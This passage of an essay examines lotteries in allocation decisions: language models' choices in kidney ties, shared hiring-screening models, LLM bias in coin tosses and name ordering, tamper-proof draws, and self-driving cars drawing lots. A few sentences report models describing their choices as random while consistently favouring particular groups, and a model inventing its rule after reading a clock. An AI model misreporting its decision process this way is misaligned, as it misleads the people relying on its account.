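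The models' preference for random decisions depended partly on the set-up. The share of random decisions was 83 per cent in the main experiment, where each model dealt with many similar cases in one conversation, but fell to 64 per cent when the researchers asked every question separately. Not all models shared the preference. Llama 4 Scout gave A the kidney almost every time and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4 mini chose B in about 20 per cent of cases, which is hard to justify on any view of responsibility.

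### Why the two studies disagree

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the patients | Age, drinking, dependent children | A past harmful habit, with equal medical prospects |
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, mostly from 2025 and 2026 |
| Option that leaves it to chance | "Flip a coin" | "Decide randomly" |
| How often people took it | About 30% | About 29% |
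| How often models took it | Rarely | About 83% |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the patients. Many people think that a patient's age or children should affect who gets a kidney, and they may expect a transplant to help a patient less if he drinks every day. The later study removed that concern by giving both patients the same prospects. Patient B's habit could then count against him only if it made him less deserving of the kidney, and most of the models rejected that reason.

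A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. The researchers also asked about hip replacements, where smoking raises the risk of infection and poor healing. With reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided randomly in every kidney case but gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85 per cent of the hip cases. But most other models changed little, and the average change across models was not statistically significant.

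The models' generation may also matter. In the analysis of written reasoning, the most capable configurations decided randomly in 98 per cent of cases and the lightweight ones in 72 per cent. Only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, was tested in both studies, and it was the most sensitive to the wording of the third option. Neither study tested the newer models on the older pairs of patients, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the cases.

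Earlier answers in the conversation may have widened the gap between the studies. The older study's series began with a choice between an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old, and a model that named one of them may have kept naming patients in later cases. In the newer study, a model that started with a random decision may have kept making random decisions. This would explain why removing the earlier answers slightly increased coin tosses in the older study and reduced random decisions in the newer one.

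### Can a system recognise a tie?

A model can mishandle a tie in two ways, which these experiments do not fully separate. It may fail to detect that nothing relevant distinguishes the patients, and choose one because of the order of their files. Or it may detect a difference but misjudge whether it should count. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reversals look like the first error. If the models in the newer study were wrong about the smoker, they made the second, because they clearly registered that he had smoked.

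Who was mistaken depends on whether people who damage their own kidneys have weaker claims to a new one. If they do, A and B are not tied, and most of the models denied A something he was owed. If past habits are irrelevant, A and B are tied, so those models were right to ask for a draw and two-thirds of the people were wrong to choose A. The percentages can't settle this moral question, and Hosseini and colleagues say they mean to describe the disagreement without endorsing either side.

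A better test of whether a system recognises ties would use two patients who are identical except for their file numbers. None of the four studies set out to test such a pair. Views about drinking or age give no reason to prefer either patient, so anyone who names one is picking arbitrarily. The researchers would repeat the question many times and swap the order of the files, because a system might ask for a draw once by chance.

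They would then ask the system which differences should count and show it pairs of patients who differ in only one respect. If it answers that age matters and smoking doesn't, it should choose a draw between a smoker and a non-smoker but pick one patient when the two are 30 and 70 years old. Finally, they could apply the small-improvement test by slightly improving one patient's prospects. If the system still chooses a draw, it may be treating the patients as on a par, judging the improvement too small to count, or just avoiding the choice.

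A hospital can make the task easier by listing in advance what counts. If its list leaves out past smoking, A and B are tied, and a program can establish this by comparing their files. It would then need an actual random draw, because the answer "decide randomly" doesn't select a patient. If the list includes smoking, that answer contradicts the hospital's policy. When Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people what should affect priority, 53 mentioned health habits, and only five listed them among the things that should not. A tie-breaker built from such answers would give A the kidney every time, while most of the newer language models would answer "decide randomly" for the same two patients.

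## One screening model and many equal applicants: is a model's pick a random draw?

Suppose Frost and Kemp are equally qualified and apply to the same ten employers, each of which has one interview place left and must choose between them. If every employer tosses its own coin, each applicant has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of losing all ten tosses. If all ten employers instead use the same screening model, and it scores Frost at 81.2 and Kemp at 81.1, Frost gets all ten interviews.

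To any one employer, the model may look as good as a coin toss, because either way one of two equally good people gets the place. The difference appears only across employers, where the same applicant can be rejected every time. This can happen even if each employer's choice is fair. If all ten employers relied on a single coin toss, Kemp would have an even chance with each of them, but also an even chance of being rejected by all ten.

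| How the ten employers choose | Kemp's chance with each | Chance that Kemp gets no interview |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own coin | 50% | 0.1% |
| One toss decides for all ten | 50% | 50% |
| Each makes its own draw, with odds of 90 to 10 for Frost | 10% | 35% |
| All use one model that ranks Frost first | 0% | 100% |

### Arbitrary decisions repeated at scale

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that Kemp has little ground for complaint if one employer rejects her arbitrarily, but a serious one if the whole market does. If a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, Kemp might object that nobody could have predicted or understood this rule, but Creel and Hellman doubt that applicants have a general right to predictable or comprehensible hiring. She might object instead that the rule is useless for finding good staff, but the manager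 doesn't owe it to her to pursue the company's interests well. An employer may still wrong her by breaking a promise about how it will choose. It also wrongs her if it rejects her for her race, even if doing so helps the company.

Kemp can apply elsewhere if only one manager cares about shoelaces, but not if every employer uses a tool with that rule built in. Creel and Hellman call such tools "algorithmic leviathans". Being shut out of most jobs in a field harms a person so much that it needs a justification, and a useless rule has none. Even an accurate tool may not have a good enough justification, because the only reason to use it is that it helps companies get what they want.

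According to *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor, HireVue. Different companies may adapt the software, but their decisions can still be correlated. Competition between vendors would not necessarily prevent this, because models trained on the same data can learn the same chance patterns. For example, if the few graduates of one college in a widely used dataset all happened to be poor employees, several vendors' models might mark down everyone from that college.

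The argument leaves it unclear who has wronged Kemp. The tenth employer to adopt the model does only what the first did, and each could have given her at most one interview. The vendor or a regulator is better placed to act. Creel and Hellman would like the state to break up monopolies in screening software. They also recommend keeping several models that perform about equally well and choosing one at random for each decision.

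### Equally accurate models that disagree

That remedy works only if good models disagree about individuals, and they often do. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe two models that a selective American university used to score 19,545 applications. The researchers built both the same way but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks admitted applicants above rejected ones, the models scored 86.9 and 87.8 out of 100. Each model sorted the applicants into ten bands. The two models put 73.2 per cent of applicants in different bands, and the average gap was about one and a half bands. Disagreement was most common in the middle, where decisions are hardest.

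For each application, the admissions officers saw the score of one model, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which may be due to chance. The officers read the whole file and used no automatic cut-off, so their own judgement seems to have kept most of the disagreement from affecting admissions. A small increase would still matter, because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in. The data cannot rule out an increase of one percentage point, which would have improved their chances by a quarter. And if a company rejects everyone below a certain score without reading further, the choice of model decides the outcome for any applicant whom only one model scores above the cut-off.

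Even so, choosing between models at random may not help Kemp. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, point out that there are more than three million ways to choose ten people from 25 who are all qualified. A set of equally accurate models finds only some of these selections. They used hospital data to simulate choosing patients for a care programme from 1,000 candidates at a time. They produced many models of similar accuracy by four methods and let each select the patients it scored highest. Any two of these selections agreed on whether to include a given patient about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for two selections drawn from all those that included equally many qualified patients. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 per cent of the qualified patients were not selected by any model.

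The comparison is demanding, since nobody can list all the equally good selections until they know who was qualified. But the finding about patients who never got a place doesn't depend on it. If something in Kemp's application makes every good model score her slightly too low, she will lose whichever model the employer draws. The employer has to draw among the applicants, not the models, to give her a chance.

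### Lotteries among applicants

Jain, Creel and Wilson propose weighted draws based on the two conditions behind Broome's weighted lottery: stronger claims get a greater chance, and weaker ones keep some chance. Ranking applicants and taking the top few fails both conditions, because everyone below the cutoff has zero chance, even if some have stronger claims than others. An unweighted lottery meets the first condition only if all the claims are equal.

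Their basic method fills one place at a time. Suppose three applicants have claims of strength 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and there are two places. The claims add up to 2, so in the first round the applicants' chances are 45, 30 and 25 per cent. If the first applicant wins, the other two compete for the second place with chances of 0.6/1.1 and 0.5/1.1, or about 55 and 45 per cent. Over both rounds, the three applicants' chances of getting a place are about 79, 65 and 56 per cent.

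An employer, however, has only a model's estimate of the strength of each applicant's claim. The information in an application may not separate people well. In a well-known American census dataset, 95 per cent of people share their recorded features with both high and low earners. Some predictions are also much less stable than others and can change when developers remove a single other person from the training data. Jain, Creel and Wilson think it unfair to treat such predictions as certain, especially when the same person will face the same error repeatedly.

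They therefore suggest three ways of limiting the draw to doubtful cases:

- **Near the cut-off.** With 20 places, the employer might give ten to the top ten applicants and hold a weighted draw among the next twenty for the rest.
- **Where models disagree.** The employer trains several models on different samples of the data. Applicants whom every model puts in the top group get a place, and those whom only some models put there enter a draw, weighted by how many models chose them.
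- **Unusual applicants.** If the training data contain few people like a certain group of applicants, any places that the ranking would have given to members of that group go into an unweighted draw among all of them.

The researchers tested these methods on Swiss records from 2003, with the aim of giving help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. One in four people could get a place. The results for one type of model, a random forest, show how little accuracy the draws cost:

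| Who enters the draw | Places decided by the draw | Places that went to the right people | With ranking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People near the cut-off | 32% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| People on whom models disagree | 32% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Unusual people | 1% | 64.0% | 64.4% |

Randomizing loses little accuracy partly because the ranking was poor. More than a third of the places went to people who would have found work within a year anyway. Randomizing would lose more accuracy with a better model. In a separate simulation with several decision-makers, a draw near the cut-off lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2 per cent and reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20 per cent.

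Some critics object to even a small loss. Jain, Creel and Wilson reply that the loss may not be real, since a small gap between two predictions may be mere error, as it might have been for Nash and Boyd. This is convincing near the cut-off, but it would not justify passing over a clearly stronger applicant. Another objection is that human managers' inconsistency already provides enough randomness. But that inconsistency doesn't follow the strength of people's claims, and prejudice can make it disadvantage the same people each time. The researchers reject lotteries in criminal justice because a defendant's guilt does not depend on how he compares with other defendants.

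A draw near the cut-off creates two new cut-offs. In the example with 20 places, the tenth applicant is certain of a place while the eleventh has roughly an even chance, and the thirtieth may get a place while the thirty-first cannot. A tiny change in score can move someone across either line. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) is a later attempt to make the odds change gradually.

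This paper is also in tension with Creel's work with Hellman. If one arbitrary rejection does not wrong Kemp, it is odd that a single employer should owe her a lottery. Jain and colleagues suggest an answer in their 2025 paper. They accept that choosing one good model is not arbitrary but say it may still be unfair, either because many employers use the model or because the choice violates someone's claim. So a single employer owes Kemp a draw only if her merit gives her a claim to the interview. Those who think private employers owe applicants no such draw can still object when all ten reject her.

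### How a language model picks

The software draws each word of a language model's answer at random from the model's probabilities, so the model's pick can be a random draw without giving equal applicants equal chances. If an employer asks for one name and the probabilities are 90 per cent for Frost and 10 per cent for Kemp, Frost is nine times as likely to be picked.

Asking the model repeatedly doesn't even out the applicants' chances. In a thousand separate conversations, it will name Frost about 900 times. If the employer asks three times and takes the majority answer, Frost's chance rises from 90 to 97 per cent.

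Changing the temperature does not help much either. This setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities, as Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?*. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, Frost's 90 per cent becomes 98.8 per cent. At 2 it becomes 75 per cent, and no temperature brings it down to 50. At zero, the software always takes the most likely word, so Kemp has no chance. If the model reasons before it answers, chance also affects the reasoning, but the finished reasoning may leave only one name likely.

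A trick devised by the mathematician John von Neumann can turn a lopsided draw into an even one. The employer asks the same question in two separate conversations. If the answers differ, he takes the first. If they match, he discards them and asks twice more. If the model picks Frost with probability 0.9 and Kemp with probability 0.1, "Frost, then Kemp" and "Kemp, then Frost" each have a probability of 0.09, so each applicant has an even chance. The employer would need about eleven questions on average with these odds. But the method never produces a result if the model always gives the same name, and tossing a coin is much simpler.

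### What happens when models toss coins

A coin toss is the simplest test, and many models fail it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model tossing an imaginary coin 200 times got heads about 85 per cent of the time. On another task, stating the desired odds made the results worse. The desired split was 70 to 30, or odds of 2.3 to 1, but including it in the instructions raised the odds in favour of the model's most likely answer from about 665 to 1 to about 2.5 million to 1.

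The language of the request also affects the result. Zheng and colleagues asked each of their seven models for 50 coin tosses in several languages. GPT 5.1 gave heads 84 per cent of the time in English and 54 per cent in Chinese. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, the figures were 32 and 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "tails" in English but switched to "heads" in French. A fair coin could easily give 54 per cent heads in 50 tosses, but not 84 per cent.

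*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that large models asked for random numbers were at least as biased as small ones. Reasoning can sometimes help. In Betley and colleagues' test with leisure activities, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned for as long as the settings allowed.

The order of equal options can also affect which one a model picks. Foster had six models play a game in which each player chooses one of two letters. In one version, the payoffs gave the models no reason to favour either letter, and a player who wants to be unpredictable should choose each half the time. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, each chose the first-listed letter in 348 to 355 of 360 games. Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, did so in all 1,440. Because Foster had listed each letter first equally often, the totals for the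 two letters were nearly even and hid the bias.

When the payoffs favoured one letter, order mattered much less to most of the models that reasoned. Something similar may hold for moral choices. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models faced 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers that reflected the values of different cultures. Order had little overall effect. For example, when models chose the Confucian Asian answer, it was listed first 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 10 per cent if order made no difference. In the kidney experiments, too, swapping two patients reversed a model's choice only in pairs that differed in number of dependents. Order seems to matter most when a model has little other basis for choosing, as in a tie.

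An employer could toss a coin to decide whose application to list first. This would cancel a bias that came only from order, as it did for the biased envelope. But the coin alone would then make the pick fair, so the employer could leave out the model.

Labels and trivial details can also sway a model's choice. Foster found that Nemotron 3.5, with reasoning switched off, chose an option 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Zheng and colleagues showed models four pictures of a rose that were identical except for a blur on the edge of one, too slight for a casual viewer to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to choose at random, picked the blurred rose 44 times out of 50 in English and every time in Chinese. An odd font in Kemp's application might conceivably have a similar effect.

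### Names on equal applications

A model choosing between Frost and Kemp also sees their names, which cannot affect a coin toss. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers from small models that had to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names. The order of the names had the largest effect. Depending on the model, the first name was 2.5 to 22 times as likely to be chosen as the second, a chance of about 71 to 96 per cent. Gender, age, popularity and race had smaller effects. The sentences concerned things like birthdays and tax returns, so the results are better evidence of what models associate with names than of how they would hire.

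Tests with matched applications come closer to Kemp's case. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compared five models' scores for Japanese applicants who had identical qualifications but male or female names. Women scored 0.162 points higher on average. Even a small gap can decide between equal applicants if an employer ranks them by score. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman would rank higher in about 59 per cent of pairs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, although they recommended lower pay for women.

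*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews other studies, which variously found preferences for white women's names, less favourable advice for women and minorities, and bias against men. In one, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job, and interview rates then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points. The studies used different models, candidates and tasks, so an employer cannot tell from them whether a particular model will favour Frost or Kemp.

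A model's claim to have chosen at random is unreliable. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases where two models had to choose between social groups and gave answers that described the choice as random. Random choices would have scored about 50 per cent on the scale used, but these scored from 65 to 98 per cent, which means that the models kept choosing particular groups.

### What would make it a real lottery

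The randomness has to come from outside the model. Foster found that models followed prescribed odds closely when they could use a random number generator, but showing them a record of their own earlier choices was not enough. A model that interprets the number can still bias the result. Betley and colleagues measured the correlation between how highly GPT-5.5 had rated an activity and how often it picked that activity "at random" (0 means no connection). The correlation was 0.82 without tools, 0.53 when the model could read a clock and 0.14 when it could use a coin-toss tool.

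With the clock, the model often read the time first and made up the rule afterwards, rather than deciding beforehand that an even final digit meant the first activity. Claude Opus 4.7 did this too. It had rated climbing a mountain well above an evening in a nightclub. In one conversation it took an even number to mean the mountain. In another, where that rule would have chosen the nightclub, it used a different rule and chose the mountain again. A coin toss makes this harder because most people, and apparently most models, take heads to mean the first option.

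People can change the rule afterwards as well, so the employer should commit to everything in public before the draw. A simple version has four steps:

1. The employer declares that Frost and Kemp are tied, and assigns even numbers to Frost and odd numbers to Kemp.
2. It publishes this rule along with the source of the number, such as next Saturday's national lottery.
3. After the lottery, anyone can apply the rule and see who has won.
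4. The employer records the result in a log that it cannot later edit, kept by somebody else.

If the employer wants to keep the names private, it can instead publish a hash of the document, which is a short string of characters calculated from the text. With a good hash function, nobody can find a second text that gives the same string, so once the employer reveals the document, Frost and Kemp can check that it matches the published hash. The document should also contain a long random code, because otherwise an outsider could guess the names, calculate the hash of each guess and see which one matches.

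Frost and Kemp could even draw lots without the national lottery. Each secretly chooses 0 or 1, adds a random code and publishes the fingerprint. They then reveal their choices, and Frost wins if the two numbers match. The chances are even as long as one of them chose at random and independently of the other. Whoever reveals second will know the result first and might refuse to reveal their choice, so the rules should count a refusal as a loss.

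If all ten employers use the same public number, such as Saturday's lottery, and all assign the even numbers to Frost, a single draw decides every interview, as in the second row of the table at the start. To avoid this, each employer should put the lottery number and its own vacancy's reference number through a hash function together and use the result. The ten draws then behave as if they were independent, and Kemp's chance of ten rejections falls back to about 1 in 1,024.

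### Asking again until the answer suits

None of this helps if the employer can repeat the draw in private. Suppose a manager wants Frost and uses a fair generator, stopping at the first result he likes. Frost's chance of getting the interview is 1/2 with one attempt, 3/4 with two and 1 − (1/2)ⁿ with n, which comes to 99.9 per cent with ten. A model that heavily favours Kemp would only slow the manager down. If it picks Frost one time in ten, 22 attempts give the manager a 90 per cent chance of getting Frost at least once.

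The manager may have an honest reason to ask again, such as noticing that he forgot to attach a reference or worded the question badly. But he is more likely to look for such mistakes when the answer disappoints him. Starting again in a chat window takes a few seconds, and Kemp sees only the final answer and cannot tell whether it was the first or the tenth.

The log prevents this only if it shows every attempt. A manager who keeps the log himself can leave out the draws he disliked. If he can publish as many commitments as he wants, he can prepare five draws for the same vacancy and later reveal only the one that Frost won. Each vacancy should have one numbered entry, made before the draw, and the first result should count. The remdesivir lottery had a similar rule.

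The rules should also say in advance what would make a draw void, such as an applicant's withdrawal. The employer must finish comparing the applicants before the number comes out. Otherwise, a manager who sees Kemp win can have the screening model compare the two applications again and then claim that Frost was slightly better.

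## The self-driving car that could draw lots

A car about to crash has only a fraction of a second to act, but its computer can generate a random number in that time. Suppose an empty self-driving car, on its way to collect a passenger, is caught in an accident it did nothing to cause. There are pedestrians on both pavements, and the car cannot avoid them all. Steering left will kill one person, and steering right will kill two. Its program could always steer toward the one, or it could draw lots.

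### Keeping machines out of moral judgement

Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the Saclay nuclear research centre in France, argues in his lecture *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* ("Delivering the computer from evil", 2017) that a draw is the only ethically acceptable answer to such dilemmas. A program that follows a fixed rule needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, but people refuse to rank human lives, and Grinbaum thinks it makes no sense to demand that engineers do it for them. The program would not understand the ranking either, since it learns the words "good" and "evil" from human data without knowing good and evil. People will still judge the machine as if it had taken sides. Grinbaum's remedy is a draw, which he considers neither good nor bad.

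In *Randomness*, an interview published by the French telecoms company Orange, he says the purpose of drawing lots is "removing the machine from the field of ethical judgement". He says good and evil should remain human concepts, and machines should not become moral agents. He does not claim that drawing lots makes the death any less bad.

Grinbaum illustrates this with the biblical story of Achan. Israel has lost a battle because somebody stole forbidden goods. In the Talmud's version, God refuses to inform on the thief and tells Joshua to cast lots. The lot falls on Achan, who protests that it could have fallen on Joshua. Joshua replies that the tribes will divide the promised land by lot too, and Achan confesses. Grinbaum thinks Achan understood that trust in the procedure mattered more than his own life. But Achan was guilty and the lot was supposed to find the culprit, whereas the pedestrians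 have done nothing wrong. The division of the land is a closer parallel, because there the lot decides who gets what among people who each have a claim.

The argument also proves too much, because a program that may never rank outcomes should draw lots between hitting one pedestrian and hitting a hundred, or between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a litter bin. Nobody wants that, so the designers have to rank some outcomes before any draw takes place. They must then make a moral judgement about which outcomes the program should treat as tied.

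### Whether the draw must really be random

Grinbaum's interviewer, the data analyst Frédéric Serval, objects that computers do not produce true randomness. An ordinary random number generator calculates its numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The computer scientist Serge Abiteboul has told Grinbaum that the proposal would need irreducible randomness, for example from a quantum device. Grinbaum disagrees, and told Orange that it is enough if users think the choice is random. One of his examples is a program with "undefined behaviour", which contains instructions whose results nobody specified, so the programmer cannot know them.

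This fits his aim. If the draw is meant to stop people from treating the machine as a moral agent, their beliefs about the draw are what matter. For the pedestrians, the actual odds matter too. A calculated number can give them a real lottery if the seed is secret and the generator gives each side an even chance. But if the manufacturer installs the same seed in every car, each car's first draw will have the same result, and such crashes are so rare that hardly any car will ever make a second draw. If that first result is "left", every car steers left on its first draw, while everyone still believes that the cars draw lots. Undefined behaviour is no better, because nobody knows the odds and the same program might steer left every time.

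Serval asks whether users would have to have faith in the machine. Grinbaum prefers the word "trust" and admits that trust is hard to maintain, because many people find it unfair when an authority tells them it will draw lots. A manufacturer whose draws only looked random could lose that trust as soon as somebody inspected the code. Giving every car its own secret seed from a physical source costs little and avoids this problem.

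### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, chaired by a former constitutional judge. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains twenty rules. Cars must damage property or injure animals if this prevents injury to people. The ninth rule forbids programs from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

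None of the rules mentions drawing lots. Choosing between two pedestrians by lot would comply with the ban on personal features, but so would a program that always steered left. It is harder to settle whether a program may count people. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It followed a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for other potential victims. Yet the commission thought that a program that minimised casualties could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

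The comparison favours counting over drawing lots. If each of the three pedestrians was equally likely to be the one on the left, they were in the same position as Batman's hostages, and a program that saves the two gave each of them a better chance of survival than an even draw. But on real streets, people rarely benefit equally from such a program. A widower who always walks alone will never be one of the two, so he would die in every crash like this, while a draw would save him half the time.

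The commission reached no consensus about cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) reports that the commission's rules became the basis of Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act. The act requires an accident-avoidance system but settles such dilemmas only in part. Kirchmair wants the law to settle them so that private companies don't have to. He gives minimising harm a prominent role, possibly even where that means offsetting some lives against others.

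### What the draw costs

With an even draw, the expected number of deaths is (½ × 1) + (½ × 2), or 1.5. Always saving the two costs one life. Timmermann's lottery, with all three names in the hat, falls in between:

| Rule | Chance that the one survives | Chance that the two survive | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the two | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Timmermann's lottery | 33% | 67% | 1.33 |
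| Even draw | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |

In a hundred such crashes, an even draw would therefore kill about fifty more people than the rule of saving the two. Only someone who denies that numbers count, as Taurek did, can regard this case as a tie. With one pedestrian on each side, a draw does not increase the expected number of deaths.

The program can only estimate risks. The commission noted in 2017 that no car could yet assess the effects of an accident as reliably as textbook dilemmas require. When two risks differ by less than the likely error, the reasons for drawing lots between Nash and Boyd also apply. Krügel points out that a self-driving car distributes risks among road users even in ordinary traffic, for instance by leaving more or less room for a cyclist. Drawing lots would make little sense there, since the car can usually share out the risk by choosing a position in between.

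### Would people want the car to draw lots?

*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports three studies of whether people would accept machines that randomize. The first put money at stake because the researchers could not put participants in physical danger. Students in a German laboratory did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70, about an hour's pay for a student assistant. In each group of four, one person then had to decide whether one of the others would lose his earnings or the remaining two would lose theirs. That person could also let the computer choose at random, with even odds.

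| | Harm one | Draw | Harm two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choice (52 deciders) | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Real money (50 deciders) | 48% | 46% | 6% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that a draw appeals more when the consequences are real. Support for a draw was 11 percentage points higher in that case, but with about fifty people in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that many people chose a draw even though it would harm more people on average.

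In other experiments, some people avoid finding out whom their choices have hurt. That cannot explain why deciders chose the draw here, because they knew beforehand that they would learn who had lost the money. The design does not rule out that they disliked having to choose or enjoyed a gamble. The researchers argue against the second explanation by noting that older participants chose the draw slightly more often, although older people generally take fewer risks. This evidence is indirect because nobody measured the deciders' attitudes to risk.

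The second study examined whether people used the draw because they disliked choosing. Another 72 students divided 100 points among three deciders according to how moral they found each one's decision. Half of them gave the most points to the decider who had used the draw, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to the one who had harmed a single person. The averages were almost equal, at 45.1 and 43.6 points. Bodenschatz and colleagues infer that the draws in the first study came from moral conviction and not from a wish to avoid deciding. But the raters were judging somebody else's choice, and a decider might have used the draw to escape an unpleasant decision even if half of all observers would have approved. The two motives can also go together, because a person may dislike choosing a victim because he thinks it wrong.

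In the third study, Americans answered questions online about two machines. The first was the empty car with one pedestrian on one side and two on the other. Of 389 people, 67.6 per cent wanted it to kill the one and 30.6 per cent wanted it to draw lots. The researchers had expected less support for drawing lots in a country with a utilitarian tradition than in Kant's Germany. Support was lower than among the Germans with real money at stake, but close to that among the Germans who chose hypothetically. The American question was also hypothetical, so the comparison is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

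The second machine was a hospital algorithm that had to send the only available specialist to one of two COVID-19 patients. One was 50 years old with a 75 per cent chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85 per cent chance. Of 372 people, 51.1 per cent wanted a draw, 32 per cent chose the older patient and 16.9 per cent chose the younger. A draw was more popular than in the car case, as one would expect when it does not clearly lead to more deaths. People seem willing to draw lots even though the patients may be on a par rather than equal.

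None of these participants stood to be harmed by the machine. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) considers cars that must choose between their own passenger and several other people. Many people approve of cars that would sacrifice the passenger but do not want to buy one. Randomizing might be a compromise, since it would give the buyer some protection. This would be difficult in Germany, where the commission's ninth rule says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. If the others are bystanders, a draw would break that rule whenever the passenger won. The conflict may be milder when the car is distributing risks instead of certain deaths, because people in Krügel's representative German survey were willing to accept some risk to benefit other road users.

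### A coin toss and an equal chance

Older experiments found much stronger resistance to deciding by chance. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) described a car accident that critically injured a woman of 69 and a man of 32. The hospital had one place in intensive care. The man had more years to live, but he had caused the accident. Of the Dutch students who judged these arguments, 59 per cent found them equally strong. Of those who had to say what to do, only 17 per cent would toss a coin.

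Resistance to the coin toss depended on what was at stake. When two friends could not agree on a play or a concert, 52 per cent were happy to toss a coin. Even in the accident case, support rose from 23 to 48 per cent when the two doctors were described as stubborn and so unlikely to agree. Making the patients more alike did not by itself make a coin toss more acceptable. When both were middle-aged women and neither was to blame, students rated its acceptability at 3.0 out of 10, compared with 3.3 for the original pair. The rating for the two women reached 5.5 only among students who had just seen the original pair and could compare the cases.

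Wording made the largest difference. In one experiment, 30 per cent wanted to "toss a coin" between the original patients, but 67 per cent would "use a random device" and 78 per cent would give the two an equal chance, although all three descriptions mean the same thing. Keren and Teigen conclude that people approve of the principle but hate the practice. The language models in the kidney experiments were much less sensitive to such changes of wording.

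This probably explains part of the support for the hospital algorithm. Bodenschatz and colleagues adapted its two patients from Keren and Teigen's kidney case, in which the patients were 50 and 57 and the chances of success were also 75 and 85 per cent. Only 26 per cent of the Dutch students in that study chose a coin toss, about half the share of Americans who later chose a "random draw" by the algorithm. The studies also differed in country, year and whether there was a pandemic, and people may find it more natural for a computer to draw a random number than for a doctor to toss a coin. No experiment has separated these explanations by having a doctor and a machine make the same draw.

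Keren and Teigen's title calls coin tosses "inappropriate but fair", but "fair" needs qualifying. Students ranked the coin as the fairest of four random methods, but only 36 per cent thought that tossing it was the fairest way to choose between the accident victims. The coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 in a kidney case where the doctor was related to one of the patients. This is close to Stone's defence of lotteries, since people accept the coin more readily when they can see the bad reason it excludes. A manufacturer might therefore gain more support for a draw by explaining that it prevents the program from favouring the company's own customers than by praising chance.

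Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that even utilitarians might accept draws if they made people more willing to have self-driving cars. For example, suppose the cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and face ten choices a year between one victim and two. Draws would cause about five extra deaths a year. Introducing the cars a month earlier would save about 83 lives, enough to offset those extra deaths for sixteen years. But two-thirds of the Americans wanted the car to save the two, so a draw might put off more people than it won over.

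### What the designer still has to answer for

A draw may remove the car from moral judgement, but not its designer. Long before the crash, the designer decides which manoeuvres the program considers, how close two estimates must be before it draws lots, and what the odds are. If the designer leaves out hard braking, the draw may kill somebody whom the brakes would have saved. Keren and Teigen note that people are normally held responsible only for results they could control and foresee, which makes responsibility for the result of a toss a puzzle. It is less of a puzzle for the designer, who cannot foresee which group will die in a particular crash but can foresee that, with even odds, each group will die in half of such crashes.

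If the car follows a fixed rule and kills the pedestrian on the left, the designer can tell the parents that the car always saves the larger number. They may reject the rule, but they know what to argue against. If the car draws lots and kills the two people, he can tell their families that the company gave both sides the same chance. They can reply that the company knew how to save more people and chose not to. The designer has to defend the draw just as he would have to defend the fixed rule, and he avoids only the complaint that he decided in advance which side would always lose.

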